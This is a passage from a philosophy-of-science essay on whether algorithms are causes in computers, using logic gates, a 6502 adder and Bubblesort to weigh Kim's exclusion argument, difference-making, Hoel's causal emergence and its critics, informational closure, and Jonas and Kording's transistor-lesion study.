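| 3.0 V | low | no | yes |
| 2.0 V | low | no | yes |
| 0.5 V | high | no | no |

The output is low exactly when the input is high. An input of 3.0 V would have had the same effect as 3.1 V, so the input being high made the difference, rather than its exact voltage.

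Yablo replies to Kim that being at 3.1 V is one way of being high, just as being scarlet is one way of being red, so the two causes are not separate as two engineers are. When a target's being scarlet is enough to make a pigeon peck, nobody concludes that its being red had no effect.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. A property F makes a difference to a property G if two conditions hold:

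(i) in the most similar situations where F is present, G is present;

(ii) in the most similar situations where F is absent, G is absent.

Their example is a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. Suppose a patient takes 150 mg and recovers. As the cause of the recovery, "a dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because some doses above 50 mg, such as 100 mg, would not have worked. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because the patient would also have recovered on 200 mg. Only "a dose of at least 150 mg" meets both conditions.

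List and Menzies also apply the test to an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average. Under Kim's principle, the cause of the reach is the exact firing pattern, because it was sufficient and the intention supervenes on it. List and Menzies reply that a sufficient condition need not be a cause, since it can contain any amount of irrelevant detail.

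### When one level excludes the other

List and Menzies argue that, if causes are difference-makers, whether Kim's principle is true depends on the system. In some systems the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one, as Kim thought. In others the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, or both are causes. Philosophers on both sides had mostly assumed that careful thought about the concept of causation would settle the question.

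We can get all three results from a single wire at 3.1 V. Imagine that, in addition to the ordinary gate, there is a test lamp that lights only when the voltage, rounded to one decimal place, is 3.1 V. Suppose also that the supply is either steady, in which case an input of 3.0 V would be a small departure from normal, or unsteady, in which case 3.0 V is as normal as 3.1 V.

| Effect | Supply | Does "high" make the difference? | Does "3.1 V" make the difference? |
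|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's output goes low | steady or unsteady | yes | no |
| Lamp lights | unsteady | no | yes |
| Lamp lights | steady | yes | yes |

With the gate, "3.1 V" fails the second condition because the nearest alternative, 3.0 V, gives the same output. List and Menzies call such a causal relation realization-insensitive, because the effect would have been the same if the higher-level cause had taken another physical form. With the lamp and the unsteady supply, "high" fails the first condition, because an input at 3.0 V is also high and leaves the lamp dark. With the steady supply, the wire is at 3.1 V in all the most similar situations where it is high, so "high" passes. "3.1 V" passes too, because the lamp goes out at 3.0 V. In that case, neither cause excludes the other.

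Digital circuits are almost ideal cases of realization-insensitivity, because their designers worked to make the exact voltage irrelevant. This supports treating "high" as a cause, but "high" means "above 1 V", which is a physical property. So we have only shown that a coarse physical property can be a better candidate for the cause than a fine one, which doesn't yet show that the algorithm is a cause. The carry and "c1 is above 1 V" always occur together on this chip, so any test based on what would have happened without one or the other must give the same result for both. The carry therefore passes, but so does the physical property, and neither excludes the other.

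By this test, the exact voltage did not cause the output, even though it was enough to produce it. A reader who finds this hard to believe may prefer a weaker conclusion, that the exact voltage and its being "high" were both causes, and "high" is the more informative one to mention. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, offers a rival theory of high-level causes based on Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether the exclusion principle fails for difference-makers.

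### Scarlet or cyan

Whether "high" is a better cause than "3.1 V" depends on the alternatives. If the alternative to 3.1 V is every other voltage, 3.1 V is a poor choice of cause because 3.0 V would have the same effect. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, considers this comparison unfair. Suppose a pigeon pecks only at red targets, and the alternative to a scarlet target is a cyan one. Changing scarlet to cyan stops the pigeon from pecking, so the two colors match the two outcomes one to one. Woodward's version of proportionality requires only such a match, so it doesn't favor "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan".

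For the gate, we can define a variable with two values, 3.1 V and 0.2 V. One gives a low output and the other a high output, so this variable is as proportional as "high or low". Franklin-Hall argues that there is always a low-level variable of this kind. One value is the exact state that occurred, and the other is any exact state that would have changed the outcome. Interventionism allows such a variable, since it only requires a variable to have at least two possible values.

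Requiring the cause's values to cover every possibility would exclude "3.1 V or 0.2 V", which omits 3.0 V, but it can make the cause too general. The pigeon would also have pecked if someone had given it food, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its cerebellum. The most complete cause would therefore be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", with "none of these" as the alternative. For the gate, it would be "the input was high, or someone grounded the output with a probe, or the power failed, or …". Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionism either can't choose between the levels or chooses explanations so general that they are nearly empty. She considers a compromise that also credits stability, meaning how well a causal relation holds up when background conditions change, but argues that it fails too. In her view, every causal theory of explanation needs stricter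 rules about variables.

Her objection covers only finer and coarser descriptions of the same cause. It doesn't cover the choice between "it adds its inputs" and the full gate diagram. There, she thinks the diagram is clearly better by interventionist standards, because it lets us answer more what-if questions. Blanchard rejects her objection, but Woodward has since settled for a weaker claim, that proportionality permits coarse variables without requiring them.

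I think the gate has an answer that the pigeon lacks.

Voltages on a real chip vary constantly, so the 6502's data sheet allows a 0.4 V margin for noise. A variable with only the values 3.1 V and 0.2 V doesn't cover what happens at 3.0 V, where the wire will often be. Facts about the chip therefore favor "high or low". They don't rule out the longer list with the probe and the power failure, but we rule it out because we asked about the gate's input. Interventionism doesn't select the right level by itself, but it does when we add how the voltages vary and what we asked.

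Leaving out detail is not enough either. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that we can make any description coarser by dropping decimal places, and usually learn nothing from it. Rounding 3.1 V to 3 V is an example. "High" is also less precise than 3.1 V, but its boundary is where the output changes.

### Ensuring without pushing

Another reply, proposed by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit in *Program Explanation* (1990), accepts much of Kim's argument. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks when the water inside reaches boiling point. A particular molecule, not the temperature, struck the glass hard enough to break a bond. But at that temperature, one molecule or another was almost certain to do this. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack. They took the term from computing, where a program ensures that a certain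 kind of thing will happen and the hardware carries it out.

In the gate, the exact voltage affects which electrons form the channel and how many there are. A high input ensures that there are enough of them. Similarly, when a sorting program finds two numbers in the wrong order, this ensures that the machine will swap them, whichever memory cells hold them. On this view, the algorithm does not itself produce the result, but an explanation that mentions it includes information that a list of electron movements lacks, namely that the result would have been the same with other electrons.

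The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "cause". Kim thinks a cause produces its effect, as one domino knocks over the next, while List and Menzies think a cause makes a difference to its effect. If causes must produce their effects, program explanation is probably the most an algorithm can provide.

But the adder's electrical description doesn't fit the idea of production very well either. When n0 drops, the switch below c1 opens, and the pull-up raises c1 to 5 V. The drop on n0 sends nothing to c1. It only stops charge from draining away, and the pull-up was connected all along. Engineers would still call the drop on n0 a cause of the rise on c1. Someone who insists that causes must produce their effects would have to deny this, and would have to reject many of the chip's physical causes along with its algorithmic ones.

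### Does Bubblesort move electrons?

The boldest reply to Kim is to deny that physical causes are sufficient. Ellis and Drossel claim that programs, which they regard as abstract, act downward on electrons. They also claim that physics is causally complete only together with its logical, social, psychological and engineering contexts.

One of their examples is Bubblesort, written to remember where the last swap took place so that the next pass can stop there. They observe that reversing one logical switch in a sorting program reverses the order of the output. The two versions sort the list 3, 1, 2 as follows.

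| Step | Swap if the first number is larger | Swap if the first number is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Compare places 1 and 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Compare places 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Compare places 1 and 2 again | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

The first program makes two swaps and the second makes one, so different currents flow through the chip. Ellis and Drossel conclude that the logic of the program governs the physics. They stress that the outcome changes even though the hardware is identical.

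The hardware is identical except for the contents of its memory. On a 6502, a programmer can turn one version of the program into the other by changing a single bit. After comparing two numbers, the first version skips the swap if the first number is smaller, using the instruction 1001 0000. The second version skips the swap if the first number is not smaller, using 1011 0000. That bit is an electrical state of a memory cell, so the two runs start from different physical states. A perfect predictor given both states would predict 1, 2, 3 for one and 3, 2, 1 for the other, without needing to know that either program sorts.

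An anonymous referee raised a similar objection, which Ellis and Drossel print in their paper. The referee argued that every input to a computer comes with physical processes at every level, so we don't need to give the abstract program any causal power of its own. Ellis and Drossel agree that the physical processes are always there but maintain that the logical levels drive them. As evidence, they say that the electrons flow differently if we alter the algorithm and enter the new code. But we can't enter new code without changing the physical state of the memory, so this experiment can't show that the algorithm does anything beyond what its physical form does.

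### Electrons under a changing voltage

Ellis and Drossel also have an argument from physics. Physicists work out how a system of electrons will develop from its Hamiltonian, an expression for its total energy. A voltage on a transistor's control terminal adds a term to the Hamiltonian:

H_V(t) = Σᵢ eV(rᵢ, t),

where e is the charge of an electron, V is the electric potential, rᵢ is the position of electron i and t is the time. As a program runs, the control voltage changes, and so does this term. The electrons' initial state is therefore not enough to determine what they will do later. Ellis and Drossel infer that the program, by way of the voltage, determines it instead.

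They are right that the initial state of the electrons in one transistor is not enough to predict their later behavior. We also need the later voltage on the control terminal, which comes from charges on other wires. If we include those wires, the power supply, and the memory that holds the program, the changing voltage is no longer an outside influence. The extra term shows that a transistor is not a closed system, but it doesn't show that something nonphysical acts on it.

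Some of their other examples involve chance. A program might take its next step when a detector registers the decay of a radioactive atom, and no earlier physical state determines when that will be. This is a good objection to the claim that physics determines everything, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is a cause, because if nothing determines when the atom decays, the program doesn't determine it either.

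They answer Kim directly by arguing that the exclusion argument leaves out how the physical state came to embody the algorithm. No law of physics necessarily produces Bubblesort, and the right sequence of symbols is far too unlikely to have appeared by accident. Bubblesort is in the memory because people wanted to sort lists. This is a good explanation of why the chip has this structure, much like Deutsch's explanation of the copper atom. But it would count against physical causes only if the programmer's typing had no sufficient physical cause, and Kim's opponents would have to show that.

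Another example is a cash machine, where a customer's agreement with the bank limits withdrawals. If the bank raises the limit, different currents flow in its computers. A referee asked whether the real cause was the physical state of some distant memory device that stores the limit. Ellis and Drossel answer that the word "cause" is right because the currents would have been different if the agreement had been different. This is a reasonable defense of calling the agreement a cause, but it isn't evidence that the physical causes were insufficient, since the agreement changed the currents by changing the memory.

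Carroll gives a general reason to doubt that a higher level adds any influence of its own. Physicists describe atoms and forces with closed sets of equations, which have as many equations as unknowns. If the equations already have one solution, another influence from a higher level would either repeat what they imply or contradict them. The Visual6502 simulator is modest evidence for this, because it runs games without any component for the program's logic beyond the bits in memory. It simulates switches and not electrons, so it can't show whether physics is complete at the lowest level, but it does show that a program needs no extra influence on the switches.

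### A milder kind of downward causation

Ellis (2012), in *Recognising Top-Down Causation*, made the more modest claim that top-down causation works through the laws of physics, without violating them, by limiting how a system's parts can interact. For example, the connections between transistors restrict where electrons can go, which allows the chip to do logic.

He describes a keystroke as three stages. Pressing a key sets a great many electrons in motion (T1), the electrons pass through the logic gates (D1), and they produce a pattern of light on the screen (B1). Together, the stages make up a process that the user sees as a single step from key to letter:

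D2 = B1 ∘ D1 ∘ T1,

where the operations apply from right to left. Nothing in this account is missing from the physics, and the step from key to letter is still a real and reliable effect.

Ellis also argues that software is not physical. A story can be in a book, on a screen or in someone's memory without being identical to any of them, and a program can also be stored in many ways. He counts anything that affects physical things as existing, so he concludes that the program exists as an abstract entity with physical effects. But a program that isn't stored anywhere doesn't sort anything. A programmer can change whether a particular machine is running Bubblesort, which is a fact about the machine, but can't change Bubblesort itself, just as nobody can change whether 641 is prime.

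### Why a reductionist need not object

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had argued that a higher-level description can contain causal information that the lowest level lacks. Aaronson disputes both Hoel's calculation and his philosophy. In his view, reductionists accept that higher-level causes exist and deny only that there is anything shocking about them. He scratched his nose because it itched, he writes, "not because of the Standard Model of elementary particles". It is also true that his nose consists of particles, and that their quantum state and the laws of physics fully determine what it does, at least in terms of probabilities. He sees no contradiction between these statements, only a vast network of mechanisms that connect them.

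The same goes for the sorted list. The machine swapped 3 and 1 because 3 is larger, and every current in the swap followed from earlier physical states. Carroll holds a similar view but warns against mixing the two vocabularies. We can describe a person in terms of reasons or particles, but he thinks that asking what feelings do to protons is something like a syntax error. This would also rule out the claim that Bubblesort moves electrons. The rule seems too strict, because engineers mix levels whenever they trace a wrong digit to a bad transistor. A mixed statement is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that the algorithm adds a force to those in the physics.

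In comments on Carroll's post, Aaronson rejects what he calls "super-reductionism", the view that we can't properly define higher-level things without referring to the lower levels. A baseball game would still be the same game if we replaced all its particles with some other material and left everything visible the same. He adds that a theory of a computer program might be more accurate than our theory of the particles in the computer. If a meteorite hit the machine, most people would say that the theory of the program no longer applied to it, not that the theory was wrong. That is true, but any theory would do well if we could set aside the cases where it fails, so some of this accuracy comes from excluding events like the meteorite, which a theory of the particles would have to cover.

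Robertson and Wilson report that most philosophers of explanation now accept that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. They add that explanations at different levels usually don't compete. For example, lightning competes with a discarded match to explain a bushfire, but not with climate change. Kim could reply that even if both explanations are true, we still need to know how the algorithm can be a cause when the voltages are sufficient. Aaronson doesn't offer a theory of causation that would answer this. The difference-making account answers it because it doesn't assume that the more one cause contributes, the less the other can.

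### What causal force an algorithm can have

We can defensibly say that an algorithm has causal force if we mean that the machine's output would have been different had it run a different algorithm on the same hardware with the same input, and that we can work out the difference from the algorithms. This is a claim about which changes to the machine affect its output. It can be true even if every voltage has a sufficient physical cause, and it doesn't imply that the program exerts a force of its own.

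The claim that Bubblesort caused the output is also a factual one, because it would be false of some machines. If a machine returned 1, 2, 3 from a stored list of answers, replacing an unused copy of Bubblesort in its memory would change nothing, so Bubblesort would not be a cause of the output. In a machine that runs Bubblesort, changing the one bit that determines when to swap reverses the list. Moving the whole program to another part of memory and adjusting its addresses to match would change far more bits, but the output would still be 1, 2, 3.

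## Measuring whether a higher level adds anything

Hoel claims that a higher-level description can contain causal information that the lowest level lacks. He scores each description of a system by how strongly one state determines the next, and the higher-level description sometimes scores better. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) quotes the information theorist Simon DeDeo, who thinks that states such as beliefs and desires are the real causes and that "a more fine-grained description would actually miss those causes". If the same is true of computers, even a perfect predictor would miss the real causes of a processor's output.

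### Effective information

To calculate Hoel's score, called effective information, we set a system to one of its possible states at random, with every state equally likely, and let it run for one step. Effective information is the mutual information between the first state and the next, which is the number of bits by which knowing the first state reduces our uncertainty about the next:

EI = H(next) − H(next | first).

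H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, we multiply each outcome's probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. H(next | first) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the first state.

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) compares a switch that turns a bulb on and off, which has 1 bit of effective information, with a dial whose 256 settings each give a different brightness, which has 8 bits. Noise lowers effective information because the same state can then lead to several different next states. What Hoel calls degeneracy also lowers it, because several states lead to the same next state and it makes no difference which of them the system was in.

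A system with n states can have at most log₂ n bits of effective information, so a description with fewer states has a lower maximum. But grouping states can remove noise and degeneracy, and sometimes this more than makes up for the loss. Hoel calls this causal emergence. For example, a network of six AND gates with no noise has 64 states but only 2.43 bits of effective information, because many of its states lead to the same next state. The best grouping has only eight states, but each leads to a different next state, so it has 3 bits.

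### Eight states or two

Aaronson reduces the argument to a system with eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight are equally likely at first, the next state is 1 with probability 7/8 and 8 with probability 1/8. Nothing is random after the first choice, so the effective information is simply the entropy of the next state:

7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

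If we group states 1 to 7 together as A and call state 8 B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If A and B are equally likely at first, the effective information is 1 bit. Leaving out detail has therefore raised the effective information above that of the eight-state description.

Aaronson objects that the two calculations start the system in different ways. When all eight states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, but the two-state calculation gives it 1/2. If we use 7/8 at the two-state level too, that level's score falls to 0.54 bits and its advantage disappears. If we instead give A and B equal chances at the detailed level, states 1 to 7 each have a probability of 1/14 and state 8 has a probability of 1/2. Both levels then score 1 bit.

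| Starting probabilities | Eight states | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for each of the eight states | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel's method compares the top left number with the bottom right one, which Aaronson calls a "normalization issue". If both levels use the same starting probabilities, the detailed description can never do worse than the grouped one, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out its group.

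The same thing happens with the two-bit adder. If all sixteen pairs of inputs are equally likely, they give 2.66 bits of information about the output. If we group the pairs by their sum and make the seven possible sums equally likely, we get log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. The higher level scores 0.15 bits more only because the second test uses 3 + 3 four times as often as 0 + 3. Four pairs share the probability of the sum 3, while 3 + 3 is the only pair that adds up to 6.

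### Counting the atoms in a light switch

Hoel wrote Aaronson a response, but Aaronson stood by the objection. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) still defends using different starting probabilities at different levels. If they had to match, we would need to count the atoms in each part of a light switch before we could measure its effect on a bulb, which scientists don't do. Hoel's earlier paper also compares a system to a communication channel. How much information gets through a noisy channel depends on which signals we send, and a good code uses signals that the noise is unlikely to confuse. On this view, intervening on groups of states is like using a better code.

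Hoel is right about how people test switches, and an engineer might well want to test every sum equally often. But the two scores then come from different experiments. In either experiment, someone who knows the detailed state can predict the outcome at least as well as someone who knows only the group. So a higher score for the groups is not evidence that a perfect predictor has missed anything.

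Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022) raises two further problems. One is that Hoel's method allows ambiguous interventions. Total cholesterol, for example, combines HDL and LDL, which have opposite effects on health, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Similarly, if we make exactly one of the adder's input wires high, the sum is 1 if the wire is a0 or b0 and 2 if it is a1 or b1. Hoel defines an intervention on a group as an equal mixture of interventions on its members. This mixture gives a definite answer, a 50% chance of each sum, but it doesn't describe any particular thing an engineer could do to the adder.

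The other problem is that grouping states and then running the system can give a different result from running it and then grouping. Suppose a counter goes from 1 to 2 to 3, then stays at 3. We group 1 and 2 as "counting" and call 3 "stopped". State 1 leads to another counting state and state 2 leads to "stopped", so Hoel's averaging gives "counting" a 50% chance of leading to "stopped". The grouped model then gives a 75% chance of having stopped after two steps, but the real counter has always stopped by then, whether it started at 1 or 2. *Causal Emergence* traces such problems to Hoel's averaging and to starting probabilities that do not come from the system itself.

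Hoel now checks each grouping for this kind of inconsistency and discards the ones that fail. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes another correction, which requires the higher-level states to predict the lower-level ones to a set accuracy.

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts the measure but not the strongest conclusion drawn from it, that the higher level gains causal power. He points out that any intervention on a higher level is also an intervention on the level below. If we make the carry high, we change a voltage. It is hard to see how the higher level could gain causal power from this when the lower level has undergone the same change. Dewhurst concludes that only our description has changed, and that effective information measures how useful a description is for explaining and controlling a system. He still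 thinks that the patterns it identifies are real in the sense of Dennett's "real patterns", which are regularities that let us make predictions from a description shorter than a complete list of the system's details. Which descriptions are more efficient in this sense does not depend on anyone's opinion.

### Sufficient and necessary causes

*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) tested whether the result depends on the choice of measure. It compared eight measures of causation, and the simpler quantities behind them, in a model system with several sets of starting probabilities. It found causal emergence in every case except when effective information was calculated from the probabilities with which the system's states naturally occur. This supports Aaronson's diagnosis of effective information, but suggests that his objection might not apply to other measures.

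*Causal Emergence 2.0* therefore replaces effective information with two of these simpler quantities:

sufficiency = P(effect | cause),

necessity = 1 − P(effect | some other state instead of the cause).

A cause is fully sufficient if the effect always follows it, and fully necessary if the effect never occurs without it. A level's score is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1.

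In Aaronson's example, every state is fully sufficient for what follows. State 8 is also fully necessary, since no other state leads to 8. But state 1 is hardly necessary for state 1 to come next, because six of the other seven states also lead there. Its necessity is 1 − 6/7, or 1/7, and states 2 to 7 have the same necessity. The average necessity is 1/4, so the eight-state level scores 0.25. A and B are each fully sufficient and necessary for what follows, so the two-state level scores 1. It still scores 1 if A has a probability of 7/8, so Aaronson's correction no longer removes the two-state level's advantage.

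This is close to List and Menzies's test for difference-makers. An input of exactly 3.1 V is sufficient but not necessary for the gate's output to go low, while a high input is both sufficient and necessary. Hoel's measure quantifies this difference. The detailed level scores lower because it includes distinctions that don't affect the outcome, even though it predicts the next state perfectly in Aaronson's example.

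Hoel also changes how the theory assigns credit to levels. The original theory selected the single level with the highest score, which reversed Kim's exclusion argument because a higher level could exclude a lower one. In the new theory, we start with the most detailed description, group its states step by step, and credit each level with whatever it adds to the score. Hoel gives the example of a computer, which we can describe by its circuitry, its machine code, or its operating system and applications. The operating system could contribute something without excluding the circuits' contribution. Hoel calls a system more complex if the contributions are spread over many levels.

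The worked examples have only eight states, far fewer than a computer. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and the number grows so fast that nobody could check every grouping for even a small chip. The theory also uses only one series of groupings from the most detailed level to the top, and a different series could change how much each level appears to add.

Hoel accepts a more important limitation: causal emergence vanishes if every state at the lowest level leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one, because the lowest level then already has the maximum score. Classical physics describes closed systems this way. The adder gives the same output for 1 + 3 and 2 + 2, but the two additions leave different charges and traces of heat elsewhere in the machine and the room. A perfect predictor that tracked all of this would find no degeneracy for a higher level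 to remove.

Hoel replies that only a model of the whole universe could meet this condition, and that such a model could not contain causes because nobody would be outside it to intervene. This is a reasonable defense of using the measure in ordinary science, where every model leaves things out. But a perfect predictor's physical description is supposed to be complete, so the measure cannot show that the description lacks something.

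### Levels that work like software

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask whether what happens at a level can be worked out without the details below it, rather than which level has the strongest causes. Their example is a computer that runs the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, but not on the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

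They call a level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full physical past does. If X is the detailed physical process and Z is the higher-level process that we derive from it, the condition is

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I is mutual information. We don't need to set any states at random, and both sides of the equation are about the same run of the same system, so Aaronson's objection to effective information does not apply.

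The other two kinds of closure require the idea of a smallest predictive machine. Each state of this machine is a group of possible pasts of a process that all give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. We can build one such machine to predict the higher level's future from the higher level's past, and another to predict the same future from the physical past. If the two machines match, the level is causally closed, which means that every physical difference that matters to its future is already visible at that level.

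A level is computationally closed if we can get its machine by merging states of the machine for the full physical process. As with causal abstraction, simplifying the data and then building a machine must give the same result as building the detailed machine and then merging its states.

Applied to the contents of a working processor's registers and memory, together with the signals on its pins, the three kinds look like this.

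| Kind of closure | What it means for the processor |
|---|---|
| Informational | Knowing that a wire is at 4.7 V instead of 5 V does not help anyone predict the next digits. |
| Causal | Anyone who wants to change the next digits has to change a present digit, and not just a voltage within its permitted range. |
| Computational | If we merge all the physical states that stand for the same digits, we get a machine that still follows definite rules. |

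A level that tracks only the accumulator is usually not closed. When the processor executes ADC, the new value also depends on the carry flag and a byte from memory, and the accumulator's history may not reveal either. A closed level has to include both.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. In practice, though, if researchers can observe only part of a system, a level that predicts itself well may still respond unexpectedly to interventions. For levels that we can read off from the system's present state, they also prove that informational and causal closure imply computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, because a machine may follow definite rules but be too coarse to register every difference that affects its future.

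Engineers design chips to have closed levels, but they also occur in nature. Rosas and colleagues describe a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers, in which each step picks a molecule at random and may move it to the other chamber. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion ways to distribute them, but only 41 possible numbers of molecules in the left chamber. If that number is 30, there is a 75% chance that the next molecule picked comes from the left, whichever 30 molecules are there. The number is therefore closed, and we can simulate it exactly without tracking individual molecules.

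Their model of memory is closer to computation. It is a network of artificial neurons whose connections store several patterns. Each neuron's chance of firing depends only on how closely the network's current activity resembles each stored pattern. These resemblances therefore form a closed level, and we can use them to follow the retrieval of a memory without tracking individual neurons.

Closure seems too weak to define software. The number of molecules in the gas follows its own rules, but few people would say that the gas is running a program. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that pure noise is closed too, since neither its own past nor the physical past helps to predict it. They deal with noise by comparing machines. The smallest predictive machine for noise has only one state, so the level performs no real computation. In the same way, if a chip stores a carry in one signal and its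 inverse in another, the two count as one computation.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a higher-level description is a valid compression of the lower level, not that it adds anything of its own. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the subject, similarly questions how these kinds of closure relate to the idea that emergence involves something new. These objections are fair if the goal is to find new causal powers, but they matter less if we want to know which details we can safely ignore.

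### Random seeds and wiring faults

No real computer is perfectly closed. In *Is the mind a program?* (2024), Euan McLean argues that the brain probably has no level that is both closed and simple enough for a practical computer to simulate, because so many details of its chemistry could affect which neurons fire. One reader replied that even a laptop fails a strict test of closure, because a wiring fault can change its behavior without appearing in any abstract model of it. McLean agreed that perfect closure is impossible and that closure comes in degrees.

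We can measure in bits how far a level falls short of being closed. Suppose a weak memory cell flips by mistake once in a billion operations, and someone who knew the exact charge in the cell could predict every flip. The physical description would improve predictions of the digits by about 3 × 10⁻⁸ bits per operation. The digits would not be perfectly closed, but most programmers could safely ignore the difference.

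Byrnes, who defends the view that the brain runs an algorithm, thinks strict closure is the wrong requirement because algorithms can have inputs. A sorting program takes a list, and some algorithms also take random numbers. Byrnes's example is a program that estimates a quantity by random sampling, starting from a number called a seed. If the right answer is 8, one seed might lead to 7.98 and another to 8.01. Nobody can predict the exact result without the seed, but the program runs the same algorithm in both cases, and the algorithm explains why both results are close to 8.

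McLean replied that the seed affects how the program runs only slightly, so we can leave it out of our description and still predict the answer to within a small error. If we left out a function that the program calls at every step, we could predict very little. McLean worries that the brain's chemistry may be more like that function than like the seed. Byrnes also pointed out that we can't always replace random numbers with their average. If the program received 0.5 every time instead of a random number between 0 and 1, its answer could be wildly wrong. McLean accepted this but noted that a different source of random numbers would work just as well.

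This suggests testing whether an influence from outside the level changes what the algorithm reliably achieves or only the details of a particular run, rather than whether there is any such influence. Byrnes compares two versions of the video game Super Mario 64 on chips that round numbers differently. The same long sequence of button presses will eventually produce different results on the two chips, but Mario, his movements and the game's levels are recognizably the same. We need to know how the chip rounds to predict where Mario will be after a million button presses, but not to know how he jumps.

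Inputs are less of a problem for Rosas and colleagues' definition. If a user is about to press a key and nothing in the machine signals it in advance, the machine's full physical state predicts the keypress no better than its digits do. The keypress limits both predictions equally, so it does not count against closure.

### The best possible result is a tie

A system's full physical past includes the past of any higher level, so it always predicts that level's future at least as well as the level's own past does. At best, the two predict equally well. We can then ignore the physical details when predicting that level, but this gives someone who already has a perfect physical description no reason to add an algorithmic one. Effective information seemed to show that a higher level could do better, but only because the measure compared different experiments.

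These measures are more useful for explanation. If the processor's digits are closed, they screen off the exact voltages when we explain later digits, and if they are not quite closed, we can measure how far they fall short. Not every level is closed, even if people choose levels for convenience, as reductionists can say.

We can't tell from closure which algorithm the chip is running, though. If we record only inputs and outputs, the column adder and the lookup adder get the same score on all of these measures. If we record all the registers and memory, the level is closed whether the processor is sorting a list, playing chess or running a program that nobody understands.

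## What complete access to a chip did and did not reveal

The simulator that Jonas and Kording used comes close to being a perfect predictor of the 6502's digits. They wanted to know whether someone with complete data on every wire and transistor could work out how the chip processes information. They already knew how it does this, so they were testing the methods neuroscientists use on brains. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that neuroscientists otherwise can't test their methods of analysis without the right data, or tell whether data will be useful until they have tested those methods.

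The biologist Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar point in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He treated the ability to repair a broken radio as the test of understanding it. In Jonas and Kording's retelling, the biologists would collect many identical radios, shoot metal particles at them from close range, and try to match each damaged part with a fault.

To build the simulator, the Visual6502 group removed the chip's packaging with hot sulfuric acid and took 72 photographs of the silicon, totaling 342 million pixels. The photographs did not show the layer that distinguishes the pull-ups, so the group used its knowledge of how such circuits work to infer all 1,018 of them from the wiring.

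Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second but ran at about a thousandth of the chip's speed. That was too slow for anyone to play, so the data covers the games starting up without player input. The analysis would have succeeded if it had recovered what engineering students learn about processors, from fetching and decoding instructions down to adders and gates.

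### There is no Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists often try to find out what a part of the brain does by looking at what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to the chip, disabling each transistor in turn. They counted a game as failed if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
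| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

The 2016 preprint by Jonas and Kording has the same counts as the published version. The counts add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 of these transistors, so one of the figures is probably off by one.

Some of the 186 transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games. A neuroscientist who found neurons like this might conclude that they were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to circuits such as adders, which every game uses.

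The two-bit adder shows how this can happen. Wire n0 has two switches in series below it, one controlled by a0 and the other by b0. If the a0 switch is stuck closed, the adder produces a false carry whenever the first number is even and the second is odd, and the answer is one too high.

| Sum | Working adder | Switch stuck closed | Switch cut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
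| 2 + 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Disabling the switch might crash a game that adds 0 and 1, in that order, while starting up, but a game that always puts the odd number first would run normally. The switch would then seem specific to the first game, although it does the same job in both.

The last column matters because Jonas and Kording describe their experiment as removing transistors, but they actually forced each one to stay on. Removing a transistor would have spoiled different sums, so it might have stopped a different game. Their test was also lenient, because they counted a transistor as unnecessary if the game drew its first frame, even if the fault would have ruined the score a minute later.

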